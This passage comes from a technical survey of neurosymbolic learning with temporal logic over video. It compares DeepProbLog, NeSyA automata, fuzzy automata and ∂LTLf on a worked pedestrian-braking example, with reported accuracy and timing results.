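satisfied :- \+ violated.
```

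Here "\\+" means "not", and the networks take the image of frame T as input. The car eventually brakes if it brakes in the current frame or eventually brakes from the next frame on. The video satisfies the specification if, for every frame with a pedestrian, the car brakes in that frame or a later one. Frame 3 has no next frame, so the second rule for "eventually_b" fails there, just as X fails in the last frame in LTLf.

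The running example has six uncertain facts and therefore 64 worlds, of which 43 satisfy the formula. We can add up the probabilities of these 43 worlds in four groups, according to the last frame in which the car brakes. In each of these worlds, no pedestrian is on the crossing after that frame.

| Last frame with braking | Probability | Frames that must have no pedestrian | Probability | Contribution |
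|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | none | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.021 | 2 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.01512 |
| No braking | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.189 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144 | 0.027216 |

The total is 0.814.

### From the program to a circuit

Listing worlds is impractical for longer videos, since 300 frames with two atoms have 2⁶⁰⁰ of them. DeepProbLog uses a procedure that can avoid the list:

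1. Grounding replaces the variables by constants. It works backwards from the query and keeps only the rules that can affect the answer. In the addition example with the sum 1, it discards every digit above 1. DeepProbLog then runs the networks and inserts their outputs, such as 0.8 for a(1).
2. The program rewrites the grounded rules as one propositional formula. For the braking rule, this is (¬a₁ ∨ b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ b₃) ∧ (¬a₂ ∨ b₂ ∨ b₃) ∧ (¬a₃ ∨ b₃).
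3. A compiler turns the formula into an equivalent one with two special properties. The alternatives in each "or" can never be true together, and the parts of each "and" have no facts in common.
4. These properties allow the program to replace each "or" by addition and each "and" by multiplication. The result is an arithmetic circuit, which the program evaluates from the facts upwards.

One suitable form of the braking rule is

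b₃ ∨ (¬b₃ ∧ ¬a₃ ∧ (b₂ ∨ (¬b₂ ∧ ¬a₂ ∧ (b₁ ∨ (¬b₁ ∧ ¬a₁)))))

and the corresponding calculation is

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2)) = 0.814

Each extra frame adds only a few operations to this circuit.

Grounding and compilation take most of the time. In the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tested, a simplified poker game, these two steps took 1.3 seconds per example, while running the networks and the circuit took 0.05 seconds. The circuit's structure does not depend on the networks' outputs, so DeepProbLog can reuse it. All the addition examples need only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. For the braking rule, all clips of the same length can share a circuit.

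### Gradients back to the networks

The same circuit computes the gradients. Each node holds a pair consisting of a probability and its derivative with respect to the fact of interest. Pairs combine by the ordinary rules of calculus:

- (p, p′) + (q, q′) = (p + q, p′ + q′)
- (p, p′) × (q, q′) = (pq, p′q + pq′)

For example, the innermost part of the braking circuit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2. For the derivative with respect to b₁, the pairs are (0.1, 1) for b₁, (0.9, −1) for ¬b₁, and (0.2, 0) for ¬a₁. The product of the last two is (0.18, −0.2), and adding the first gives (0.28, 0.8). The rest of the circuit multiplies the derivative, 0.8, by 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, which gives 0.121 for the whole formula. Ordinary backpropagation then carries each derivative from the network's output to its weights.

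The table compares the derivatives of the exact probability with those under Product semantics:

| Input | Exact probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| a, frame 1 | −0.136 | −0.174 |
| a, frame 2 | −0.047 | −0.168 |
| a, frame 3 | −0.143 | −0.249 |
| b, frame 1 | 0.121 | 0.155 |
| b, frame 2 | 0.180 | 0.223 |
| b, frame 3 | 0.619 | 0.686 |

The exact derivative for a fact is the probability of the query when the fact is true minus its probability when the fact is false. A pedestrian in frame 2 therefore matters only in worlds with no braking in frames 2 or 3 that would otherwise satisfy the rule. Without that braking, frame 1 probably violates the rule already, because a pedestrian is probably there and the car probably does not brake. Product does not account for this connection, and its derivative for frame 2 is more than three times as large.

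Accurate gradients do not guarantee correct symbol grounding. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a digit network on triples of images in which the third digit was the sum of the first two. The network soon labelled every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. They prevented this by adding a loss term that rewards varied labels, which worked reliably only when its weight was large enough.

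In another experiment, two networks each had to classify one coin in an image as heads or tails, and the label indicated only whether the coins matched. Out of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one, and 33 found an equivalent one, for example with heads and tails exchanged. Adding ten examples that also labelled the side of one coin raised the share of intended solutions to 92%. A few labelled frames could plausibly help similarly when swapping two atoms in a temporal formula doesn't change its meaning.

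### Probability and degree of truth

Under Product, the running example has the value 0.781 instead of 0.814, because "always" multiplies the values of the three implications as if they were independent. The individual values (0.849, 0.979 and 0.94) are exact probabilities, since each implication contains each atom only once. But braking in frame 3 makes all three implications true, so they are true together more often than if they were independent, and Product's value is too low.

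This problem affects every fuzzy semantics, because the fuzzy value of a formula depends only on the values of its parts. If p and q each have probability 0.5, the probability of "p and q" is 0.5 if p and q are the same statement, 0 if q is the negation of p, and 0.25 if the two are independent. No function of the two numbers alone can return all three answers.

The gap can be much larger than 0.03. Suppose a pedestrian is certainly on the crossing in all 100 frames of a video, and the car brakes with probability 0.7 in the last frame and never before it. The rule then has probability 0.7, but Product multiplies 100 implications, each with value 0.7, and returns about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

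Equivalent formulas are true in the same worlds, so they have the same probability. All the laws of LTLf that fail under Product therefore hold under DeepProbLog. Including the braking rule twice by mistake lowers its Product value to 0.610 but leaves its probability at 0.814. With DeepProbLog, an engineer can replace a specification with an equivalent one without changing the training objective.

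A degree of truth can still be the better choice for a vague statement. If the car slows down only slightly, 0.7 might describe the degree to which this counts as braking. In DeepProbLog, 0.7 means a 70% chance that the atom is completely true, and the result is only as reliable as the network's estimate of that chance.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve et al., 2025) presents a framework in which an engineer can switch between the two. Its intermediate language, DeepLog, is less compact than DeepProbLog but makes the choice of logic explicit. The paper's example is an alarm that should go off if a video shows a burglary or a seismic sensor detects an earthquake. With Boolean logic inside a sum over worlds, the alarm formula gives the probability that DeepProbLog computes. Replacing only the Boolean part with a t-norm gives a combination of fuzzy logic and probability.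 DeepLog compiles these versions into the same kind of algebraic circuit, which can run on graphics processors.

Derkinderen and colleagues also distinguish between rules as constraints and rules as definitions. As a constraint, the alarm rule adds a penalty when the output of a separate alarm network is inconsistent with the outputs of the burglary and earthquake networks, and some inconsistency may remain after training. As a definition, the rule computes the alarm from the other two outputs, so they cannot be inconsistent. The braking program uses its rule as a definition. Its verdict is always consistent with the networks' atoms, but nothing ensures that the atoms satisfy the rule or are correct.

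### Objects, exceptions and learned probabilities

DeepProbLog's rules can have variables for objects as well as frames. In the stack of blocks, suppose the red block rests on the green one with probability 0.9 and directly on the blue one with probability 0.1, and the green block rests on the blue one with probability 0.8. The recursive definition of "above" then gives the probability that the red block is above the blue one as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. With a variable for people, the braking rule can also refer to each pedestrian, if the perception module can tell them apart.

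Exceptions are also easy to add. An engineer could replace a(T) in the rule for "violated" by must_brake(T) and write:

```
must_brake(T) :- a(T), \+ exempt(T).
exempt(T) :- officer_waves_car_on(T).
```

A second exception needs only another rule for "exempt". In LTLf, the engineer would have to change the formula itself.

DeepProbLog can learn probabilities in the program together with the networks' weights. To test this, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the labels in the addition task with random numbers and added a fact to the program whose learned probability is the chance that a label is random. When 40% of the labels were random, the program learned a probability of 0.415. At 80%, it learned 0.803 and predicted 73.2% of the sums correctly, compared with 46.4% without the added fact and 8.8% for the convolutional network. Labels on whole videos often contain mistakes too, and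 a similar fact could account for them.

### Missing operators and the cost of inference

DeepProbLog's lack of temporal operators is mostly an inconvenience. "Next", "eventually" and "until" all have short recursive definitions, which an engineer can write once and use in every program. But the engineer has to handle details such as the last frame correctly, and DeepProbLog treats the definitions like any other rules, whereas an automaton can use the order of the frames to keep the calculation small.

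Computing time is a more serious problem. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula, and no known algorithm does this efficiently in every case. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025) points to a second bottleneck. Before counting, DeepProbLog must write out a formula that covers all the proofs of the query, and this formula can be exponentially long.

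The DPNL algorithm avoids writing out the formula. It assigns values to the facts one at a time, and a procedure called the oracle checks whether the values so far settle the query. If they do, the algorithm stops exploring that branch. For the braking rule, it could start with b₃. If b₃ is true, the formula is true whatever the other facts are, so this one branch replaces 32 worlds and contributes 0.7 to the probability. If b₃ is false, the algorithm moves on to a₃, then b₂, a₂, b₁ and a₁. This order needs seven branches instead of 64 worlds, and each extra frame adds two more. A poor order or a weak oracle can make the search much longer.

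An approximate version, ApproxDPNL, can stop early and give a lower and an upper bound on the probability of satisfaction. After searching the branches that end at b₃, a₃, b₂ and a₂, it has counted a probability of 0.772 towards satisfaction and 0.077 towards violation, so the exact answer lies between 0.772 and 1 − 0.077 = 0.923. The engineer can stop the search at a chosen error or after a chosen time, but with a time limit the size of the error is not known in advance.

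Valentin and colleagues tested the methods on sums of two N-digit numbers, with a limit of six hours per run. Each cell gives the accuracy and the average reasoning time per training example:

| Method | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 91.0%, 0.478 s | over six hours | over six hours |
| DPNL (exact) | 91.2%, 0.010 s | 87.9%, 0.108 s | 82.6%, 1.249 s |
| ApproxDPNL, limit of 0.05 s | 90.6%, 0.016 s | 86.2%, 0.051 s | 83.5%, 0.054 s |
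| Scallop, most probable proofs only | 82.6%, 0.024 s | 75.2%, 0.952 s | over six hours |
| A-NeSI, neural approximation | 89.5%, 0.021 s | 77.1%, 0.022 s | 65.8%, 0.027 s |

Guided search makes exact inference much faster, but DPNL's time still grows about tenfold with each extra digit. Addition is also a favourable case, because the oracle can check the result digit by digit. The experiments do not include temporal rules.

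### Independence and negation

ProbLog assumes that its facts are independent, but neighbouring video frames are dependent. Under this assumption, if an atom has probability 0.99 in each of 300 frames, "always" has probability 0.049, the same as its Product value. Exact inference accounts for an atom that occurs several times in a formula, but it cannot detect dependence between different atoms.

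An engineer can write such dependencies into the program. For example, the facts could describe changes between frames instead of the frames themselves, so that a pedestrian is on the crossing if they were there in the previous frame and have not left since. Suppose the pedestrian is there in frame 1 with probability 0.99 and leaves at each later frame with probability 0.0001. The probability that the pedestrian is there in all 300 frames is 0.99 × 0.9999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.961. The networks must then estimate the probability of a change, a different perception task that may be harder to learn.

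Negation in ProbLog means failure to prove, so a statement is false if the program cannot derive it. This is harmless for an atom that a network scores in every frame. For example, if a(1) has probability 0.8, its negation has probability 0.2. It is dangerous when the program lacks a fact. If an object detector finds no pedestrian behind a parked van and creates no fact for one, the program treats the pedestrian as certainly absent, and the braking rule is satisfied. An engineer can reduce this risk with an annotated disjunction over "present", "absent" and "not visible", and a separate rule for the third case.

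### Sounds and radio signals

*Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2021) is an early application of DeepProbLog to sequences. The system detects complex events, which are patterns of simpler ones. For example, shouting, breaking glass and sirens close together might indicate a riot. The system uses a general rule, sequence(S, W, T), which is true if the events in the list S occur in order within the W seconds ending at time T, when the last event occurs.

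The researchers tested a simpler pattern, in which the latest sound had already occurred within the window. They shuffled one-second clips of ten kinds of city sound, such as sirens and drilling, into a long sequence. A small network classified each second. Training used 1,000 labels for complex events and none for individual sounds.

| Window (seconds) | Accuracy on complex events |
|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% |
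| 3 | 76.5% |
| 4 | 70.7% |
| 5 | 64.0% |

Roig Vilamala and colleagues attribute the fall to the greater chance of misclassifying at least one sound in a longer window. Longer windows also make each label less informative, because the earlier sound could be in more places, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Randomly labelling 20% of the training data made little difference, but at 40% some runs failed badly. The system was slower than one that used a neural network in place of the rules, mainly because building circuits took time. Shuffling the clips also made neighbouring seconds unrelated, so the data fitted DeepProbLog's independence assumption better than a real recording would.

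*Neuro-Symbolic Fusion of Wi-Fi Sensing Data for Passive Radar* (Cominelli, Gringoli and colleagues, 2024) applies DeepProbLog to radio signals in a system called DeepProbHAR. A person moving between two Wi-Fi devices changes the signal, and DeepProbHAR uses these changes to recognise seven activities, including walking, squatting and clapping. To create the rules, the researchers measured how far each limb moved in three-second windows of video of the same scenes, then built a decision tree from six yes/no questions, such as whether the right lower leg moves. Six small networks learned to answer these questions from the Wi-Fi signal, with only the name of the activity as a label.

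Cominelli and colleagues report that the resulting movement classifiers were as accurate as models trained with detailed movement labels. Bresciani's later master's thesis, *Approaches to human activity recognition via passive radar* (2024), gives the accuracy of DeepProbHAR on the seven activities as 94.29%. Bresciani's own version, with three networks and a simplified signal, reached 90.45%.

The rules of DeepProbHAR describe only which limbs move in each window, so they could not distinguish two activities that consist of the same movements in a different order. Bresciani therefore added simple temporal rules. Since Prolog has no temporal operators, he used separate atoms for successive parts of a window, such as upper-leg movement in parts 1, 2 and 3, and combined them to express "next". In a test with only walking and squatting, two versions of the system had just two failures each.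 In these failures, both activities received a low probability, but the correct one still received the higher.

These accuracies may not carry over to new recordings. Bresciani also trained networks without rules on the Wi-Fi data. They classified about 90% of test windows correctly when the windows came from the same recordings as the training data, but their accuracy fell sharply with a different person, room or day, and even in a recording made under the same conditions an hour later. He does not report this test for DeepProbHAR, but its networks learn from the same kind of signal. If they wrongly identify which limbs are moving, DeepProbHAR will output the wrong activity even if its rules are correct.

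## Probabilistic automata for temporal formulas

An automaton reads a trace one frame at a time and stores only its current state, which contains everything about the earlier frames that can still affect whether the trace satisfies the formula. When the atoms are uncertain, a program can update the probability of each state at each frame. This gives the same exact probability that DeepProbLog computes, usually with much less computation.

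### From a formula to an automaton

To turn an LTLf formula into an automaton, a program splits each temporal operator into conditions on the current frame and on the frames after it, as the backward recursion for "until" does. For example, G φ is true if φ is true now and, unless this is the last frame, G φ is true in the next one. The program then works out which formula the rest of the trace must satisfy after each possible frame. Each distinct formula becomes a state.

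Take the braking rule, G(a → F b). If a frame has no pedestrian, or if the car brakes in it, the rest of the video must satisfy the same formula again. A frame with a pedestrian and no braking leaves F b ∧ G(a → F b), because the car still has to brake. From there, the next frame with braking restores the original formula, and any other frame changes nothing. No third formula arises, so the automaton has two states, "nothing owed" and "braking owed":

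| Current state | Condition on the frame | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | ¬a ∨ b | Nothing owed |
| Nothing owed | a ∧ ¬b | Braking owed |
| Braking owed | b | Nothing owed |
| Braking owed | ¬b | Braking owed |

The automaton starts in the state "nothing owed" and accepts a trace if it ends in that state. In the earlier five-frame drive, a pedestrian appears in frames 1, 3 and 5, and the car brakes in frame 4. The automaton moves to "braking owed" in frame 1, stays there through frame 3, returns to "nothing owed" in frame 4 and ends in "braking owed" in frame 5. It therefore rejects the trace, which matches the truth table's result.

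This automaton is symbolic because propositional formulas label its transitions. Manginas and colleagues require it to be deterministic, meaning that in every state each possible frame satisfies exactly one of the outgoing formulas. An ordinary automaton has no formulas on its transitions, so each state needs a separate transition for every combination of the atoms' truth values, which means four transitions with two atoms and over a million with 20.

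### State probabilities in the running example

With uncertain atoms, the automaton has a probability of being in each state. Let αₜ(q) be the probability of state q after frame t. The start state has probability 1 before the first frame, and each frame updates the values as follows:

αₜ₊₁(q) = Σ αₜ(q′) · P(q′ → q), over all states q′

Here P(q′ → q) is the probability that frame t + 1 satisfies the formula on the transition from q′ to q. A program can compute it by weighted model counting over the atoms of that one frame. For the running example, with a = (0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and b = (0.1, 0.3, 0.7), the values are:

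| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(nothing owed → braking owed) | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| P(braking owed → nothing owed) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability of "nothing owed" afterwards | 0.28 | 0.4764 | 0.814 |
| Probability of "braking owed" afterwards | 0.72 | 0.5236 | 0.186 |

In frame 2, for instance, the value of "nothing owed" is 0.28 × 0.93 from itself plus 0.72 × 0.3 from "braking owed", or 0.4764. The probability of acceptance is the value of "nothing owed" after frame 3, which is 0.814. This equals the total probability of the 43 worlds that satisfy the formula.

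Manginas and colleagues prove that αₜ(q) always equals the total probability of the t-frame traces that lead to state q. Their proof adds one frame at a time. A trace that reaches q in t + 1 frames consists of a t-frame trace that reaches some state q′, followed by one frame that satisfies the formula from q′ to q. Because the automaton is deterministic, each trace has only one path through the states, so the sum counts each of these traces exactly once.

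The two states also let the automaton avoid the error behind the Product value of 0.781, because it uses b only once in frame 3. By then, the state "braking owed" covers every case in which an earlier pedestrian still requires braking, so a single braking event meets the requirement in all of them.

Each frame requires one multiplication of a vector by a matrix, so the time grows linearly with the length of the video. A 300-frame video requires 300 multiplications by a 2 × 2 matrix. The program compiles the transition formulas into arithmetic circuits once, before training, and reuses them for every frame. The calculation uses only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so gradients pass back through it to the perception module.

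### The size of the automaton

The time is linear in the length of the video but not in the size of the formula. Andreoni and colleagues, following De Giacomo and Vardi, give the worst-case number of states as doubly exponential in the formula's size. In the construction above, whatever remains to be satisfied after some frames is a combination, by "and", "or" and "not", of parts of the original formula. If there are n parts, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign true or false to them, so there are up to 2^(2ⁿ) combinations with different meanings, and each could be a state.

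Even a short formula can need a very large automaton. At 25 frames a second, "a pedestrian was on the crossing exactly one second before the end of the video" takes only 25 nested X operators. But the end of the video isn't known in advance, so the automaton's state must record whether a pedestrian was on the crossing in each of the last 26 frames, which takes 2²⁶ states, or about 67 million.

Combining many simple rules also makes the automaton grow quickly. If an engineer joins K braking rules about different atoms with "and", the automaton must track whether each rule has a pending obligation, so it has 2^K states and its transition matrix has 4^K entries. Four rules need 16 states and 256 entries, and ten rules need 1,024 states and over a million entries. However, Lorello, Manginas and colleagues (2025) point out in *LTLZinc*, a benchmark for temporal reasoning, that formulas people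 write for a purpose tend to be short, and that each formula is converted to an automaton only once.

### NeSyA and exact inference

Manginas and colleagues built NeSyA (short for "neurosymbolic automata") on this method. A neural network computes the probability of each atom in each frame, the symbolic automaton turns these into a probability of acceptance, and training minimizes the binary cross-entropy between that probability and the label for the whole sequence. A user can also read the state probabilities after each frame and use them to label each moment of a video.

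The driving rule that a car should not be going fast just after its driver was tired or the road was blocked needs an automaton with three states: no restriction, "must not be fast in the next frame", and violated. The automaton stays in the second state when ¬fast ∧ (tired ∨ blocked) holds. If the network assigns probability 0.8 to "tired", 0.3 to "blocked" and 0.6 to "fast", this formula has probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.344. The automaton cannot leave the violated state, so it rejects any sequence that contains a violation.

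For their tests, Manginas and colleagues generated images in which one of two emojis shows whether each atom is true, and added random noise. They used three patterns, with three, four and six states and three, four and five atoms. For each pattern, they used 100 sequences that satisfied it and 100 that violated it for training, and as many again for testing.

NeSyA was far faster than more general probabilistic systems. On the simplest pattern, one training update on a single sequence of 15 frames took 0.02 seconds with NeSyA and 140 seconds with DeepProbLog. NeSyA was also faster than DeepStochLog, a probabilistic logic system introduced by Winters, Marra and colleagues in 2022 that uses grammar rules instead of automata. On the hardest pattern, an update on 16 sequences of 30 frames took 0.08 seconds with NeSyA and about 30 seconds with DeepStochLog. All three systems compute the same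 probability and would therefore learn equally well from the same number of updates.

### Fuzzy automata

Umili and colleagues had already combined automata with image sequences for symbol grounding, but they used fuzzy logic. Their system, which later papers call FuzzyA, gives each state a degree of truth. After each new frame, a state's value is a fuzzy "or" over all the ways to reach it, and each way is a fuzzy "and" of the values of the previous state and the transition formula. FuzzyA uses the Product versions of both operators.

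In the running example, the first frame gives 0.28 and 0.72, as before. In the second frame, the two ways of reaching "nothing owed" have the values 0.2604 and 0.216. NeSyA adds them, but Product "or" also subtracts their product, treating them as independent events that could both happen, and returns 0.420. After frame 3, the value is 0.613 instead of 0.814, and the values of the two states add up to 0.788 instead of 1. The missing 0.212 comes from subtracting overlaps that cannot occur, because the automaton can reach a state in only one way at a time.

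Lorello and colleagues call this the disjoint sum problem. They describe the error as an overestimate, but Product "or" gives too low a value for alternatives that exclude each other. The error also grows with the number of frames. If an untrained network gives both atoms the value 0.5 in every frame, the fuzzy value of "nothing owed" falls to about 0.32 after 10 frames and 0.15 after 30. The exact probability is 0.67 in both cases.

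Manginas and colleagues found a large difference in accuracy between the two systems. The table gives the percentage of test sequences that each classified correctly, averaged over five runs:

| Frames | System | Three states | Four states | Six states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | NeSyA | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| | FuzzyA | 91 | 70 | 78 |
| 20 | NeSyA | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| | FuzzyA | 77 | 69 | 70 |
| 30 | NeSyA | 100 | 94 | 97 |
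| | FuzzyA | 98 | 55 | 50 |

Half of the test sequences satisfied the pattern, so 50% is no better than guessing. FuzzyA was also slower to train, taking 86.6 minutes with the hardest pattern and 30 frames, compared with 3.8 minutes for NeSyA.

Andreoni and colleagues later reached the opposite result. In their experiments with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fuzzy automata were usually as accurate as NeSyA and took less time. The results probably differ mainly because the two groups ran different versions of FuzzyA. Manginas and colleagues used the code by Umili and colleagues almost unchanged. Andreoni and colleagues used the version in the LTLZinc software, which processes many sequences at once, rescales the state values after every frame to add up to one, and trains with binary cross-entropy. The original loss instead combines the accepting states by fuzzy connectives, with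 an exclusive "or" for sequences that satisfy the formula.

Andreoni and colleagues tested the original method under the same conditions as the new one. With eight image classes, the original recognised 19.7% of the images on average, and the LTLZinc version recognised 88.9%. On long sequences with four classes, the original classified only 33% to 38% of the sequences correctly, which is worse than guessing. Andreoni and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the loss function, so the shrinking state values were probably a smaller problem. FuzzyA's poor results in the driving task are therefore evidence against one implementation of fuzzy logic rather than fuzzy logic in general. The implementation may not explain the whole difference, however, because the tasks also differ. Each driving image shows several atoms, while each digit belongs to exactly one class.

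### Evaluation without an automaton

Andreoni and colleagues implemented their three fuzzy semantics in ∂LTLf, which needs no automaton. It applies the backward recursions directly to the network's outputs, and the amount of computation depends on the size of the formula instead of the number of states. They compared ∂LTLf, using Product, the most accurate of the three semantics, with the LTLZinc version of FuzzyA and their own implementation of NeSyA. The networks were again trained with only one label per sequence.

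The first comparison used formulas of one to four DECLARE rules and sequences of up to 10 steps. Each table cell gives the accuracy on single images and the time spent on the logic per training epoch. Both are averaged over the four combinations of rule set and image collection.

| Rules | Image classes | ∂LTLf | FuzzyA | NeSyA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 99.9%, 0.05 s | 99.9%, 0.15 s | 99.9%, 0.19 s |
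| 2 | 4 | 97.7%, 0.05 s | 97.7%, 0.32 s | 97.7%, 0.42 s |
| 3 | 6 | 93.3%, 0.05 s | 93.4%, 0.68 s | 92.3%, 1.00 s |
| 4 | 8 | 89.2%, 0.06 s | 88.9%, 3.48 s | 87.6%, 7.84 s |

The methods had similar accuracies, and none was consistently better, but their times differed substantially. Adding a fourth rule barely affected ∂LTLf but made NeSyA almost eight times slower, as expected, because the size of its automaton multiplies with each rule. NeSyA is the slowest because it computes an exact probability for every transition in every frame.

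In the second comparison, the formulas stayed fixed and the sequences grew from 20 to 200 steps. With four classes, all three methods recognised about 98% of the images at every length. With eight classes, differences appeared from 60 steps onwards. At 200 steps, the results were:

| | ∂LTLf | FuzzyA | NeSyA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image accuracy | 95.6% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| Sequence accuracy | 94.7% | 86.3% | 92.9% |
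| Time per pass | 1.57 s | 23.84 s | 32.58 s |

With four classes and 200 steps, ∂LTLf took 0.008 seconds and was over 700 times faster than NeSyA. Much of the difference between ∂LTLf's times for four and eight classes probably comes from "until", which appears only in the eight-class formula and which ∂LTLf evaluates step by step, moving backwards through the sequence. The four-class formula contains only G and F, which a graphics processor can evaluate for a whole sequence with one cumulative operation.

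These times cover the logic alone. The perception network adds the same amount to every method, so a whole training run speeds up by less than the ratios suggest. But the times also leave out building the automata, a step ∂LTLf does not need. NeSyA can be parallelized over time, although Andreoni and colleagues argue that automata prevent this because each state depends on the one before. Matrix multiplication is associative, so a program can multiply the matrices for frames 1 and 2, frames 3 and 4 and so on at the same time, then combine the results in pairs. This requires more arithmetic, because it multiplies two matrices instead of a vector and a matrix, and it would mainly suit small automata.

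Surprisingly, the approximation matches exact inference, and Andreoni and colleagues do not explain why. They suggest feeding the same outputs to each method and comparing the gradients. The results may match partly because a network trained on digits soon outputs values close to 0 or 1, where Product and the exact probability are nearly equal. The two can differ greatly when the outputs stay further from 0 and 1, as in the earlier example of 100 frames with a pedestrian, where Product returned practically zero instead of 0.7.

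The tests also leave out several difficulties of real video. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are synthetic and that their formulas join DECLARE rules instead of nesting operators deeply. They also drew each image in a sequence afresh at random.

### The LTLZinc benchmark

The comparison adapts LTLZinc, a program by Lorello and colleagues that generates image sequences for testing temporal reasoning. Its specifications use MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems, to describe relations between the images in one frame, and an LTLf formula to describe how these relations follow each other. For example, "sum" might mean that the third of three digits is the sum of the first two, and "same" that all three are equal. The formula G(sum ↔ X same) then requires "sum" to hold in a frame exactly when "same" holds in the next one.

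The generator works backwards from the automaton:

1. It converts the formula into a symbolic automaton and takes a random walk of the required length. If the walk ends in an accepting state, the sequence is a positive example, and otherwise a negative one.
2. For each transition on the walk, a constraint solver finds labels that satisfy its formula, such as the digits 3, 4 and 7.
3. The generator picks a random image for each label.

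An unguided walk can produce useless sequences. Suppose a plant must appear at least once, and each image is equally likely to show a plant, an animal or an object. In a third of the sequences, the first frame shows a plant, so the remaining frames don't affect the label. LTLZinc can therefore steer the walk away from states that determine the label early.

Each sequence comes with four kinds of annotation: the label of every image, the truth of every relation, the path through the automaton, and the verdict on the whole sequence. Researchers can choose how many of these a system may use. Lorello and colleagues describe the verdict alone as an extremely weak learning signal, partly because of the relations. If a relation only requires all images in a frame to differ, a network can permute the labels in any way and still satisfy it, and more frames can multiply the number of these wrong solutions.

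Andreoni and colleagues raise three objections to the benchmark. Its tasks mix relations with temporal rules, so a failure cannot be traced to a particular part of the reasoning. Its training procedure gives the network intermediate labels and trains it on labelled images first, which makes learning easier than in most applications. One of its four losses checks the next state of the automaton, which excludes systems such as ∂LTLf that have no automaton. Their version keeps the image collections and the three images per step but removes the relations and every label except the verdict.

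The weight of the first objection depends on the intended use, since requirements on real video often combine relations with time. The other two apply more to the training procedure than to the data, because anyone can ignore the extra annotations. The experiments show that such training is possible on purely temporal formulas, but not whether it would also work with relations.

### Surveillance video

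Manginas and colleagues tested NeSyA on real video from CAVIAR, a collection of recordings of people in public places. The task was to label each frame by whether two people were meeting, moving together, or doing neither. NeSyA received the part of the image around each person and a signal for whether the two were close to each other. Its network classified each person as walking, running, active or inactive, and a three-state automaton turned these classifications into the label for the pair.

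The comparison systems replaced the automaton with an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) or a Transformer. The table gives the F1 score on the test recordings at each learning rate, averaged over the three labels and ten runs. The score is 1 if a system finds every instance of each label without false alarms.

| Learning rate | NeSyA | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
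| 0.0001 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 0.00001 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

NeSyA reached the best score with a tenth of the Transformer's parameters. At the middle learning rate, the Transformer scored 1.00 on the training recordings but 0.68 on the test recordings, which shows that it had partly memorised the training recordings. NeSyA's scores were almost equal, at 0.87 on the training recordings and 0.85 on the test recordings.

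But there were only eight recordings for training and three for testing, with an average length of 411 frames. The best scores of NeSyA and the Transformer differ by 0.07, less than the variation between runs of either system, and Manginas and colleagues advise caution. The task also favoured NeSyA because its rule was guaranteed to match the labels, which an engineer can't expect in practice. The human labels for meetings and joint movement did not always match the automaton, so the researchers replaced them with labels that the automaton computed from the true activities. All the systems also had a label for every frame, so the result does not show that one label for the whole recording would be enough.

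### Dependence between adjacent frames

NeSyA's inference is exact only if the frames are independent given the network's outputs. It computes the probability of a trace by multiplying the probabilities of its frames, each based on the network's outputs for that frame alone. ProbLog makes the same independence assumption, which suits randomly drawn digits but not adjacent video frames.

Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing in the first frame only, and glare hides the car's brake lights for 30 frames. The network gives braking a probability of 0.1 in each frame, so the automaton accepts with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.958. If the car either brakes throughout or not at all, the right answer is 0.1. Both answers are consistent with all 30 outputs, because per-frame probabilities do not determine how the frames depend on each other. Giving the network several frames at once could improve each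 output, but separate outputs would still leave that dependence unspecified.

The automaton's state connects the frames, but it stores only what the rule needs, such as whether the car still has to brake, and not whether the car was braking a moment ago. *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) adds this kind of memory by making the probability of the next scene depend on the current scene as well as on the new input. An engineer can define the transition between scenes by logical rules, fixed probabilities, a neural network, or a mixture of these. In the glare example, suppose that the car is braking in the first frame with probability 0.1, that a car not yet braking begins to do so with probability 0.001 per frame, and that the later images add no information. The probability of braking at some point is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.999²⁹ = 0.126.

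The program must track the scene and the automaton together, which makes the set of states much larger. Two atoms allow four scenes, so the braking rule, with its two-state automaton, has only eight combinations and exact inference is still easy. With 20 atoms, the same automaton would give over two million combinations. The models by De Smet and colleagues can also contain continuous quantities such as positions, for which exact inference is generally impossible.

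They therefore use a particle filter, which represents the probabilities by a limited number of sampled scenes and moves each sample forward in time. Ordinary particle filters regularly drop unlikely samples and copy likely ones, which interrupts the gradient. De Smet and colleagues avoid this for the discrete part of the scene by computing, for each sample, the exact distribution of the next scene given the new observation. To keep this calculation small, they divide the variables into groups that are independent of each other given the observations. The gradients are estimated from the samples, so the method loses NeSyA's exactness but models time more realistically.

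Observations in these models can also be requirements. In one example, a player moves around a game with a monster, and the model is conditioned on the player being safe at every step. It can then compute the probability of losing at any later time from only an image of the first step, because the transition rules describe how the game changes after that.

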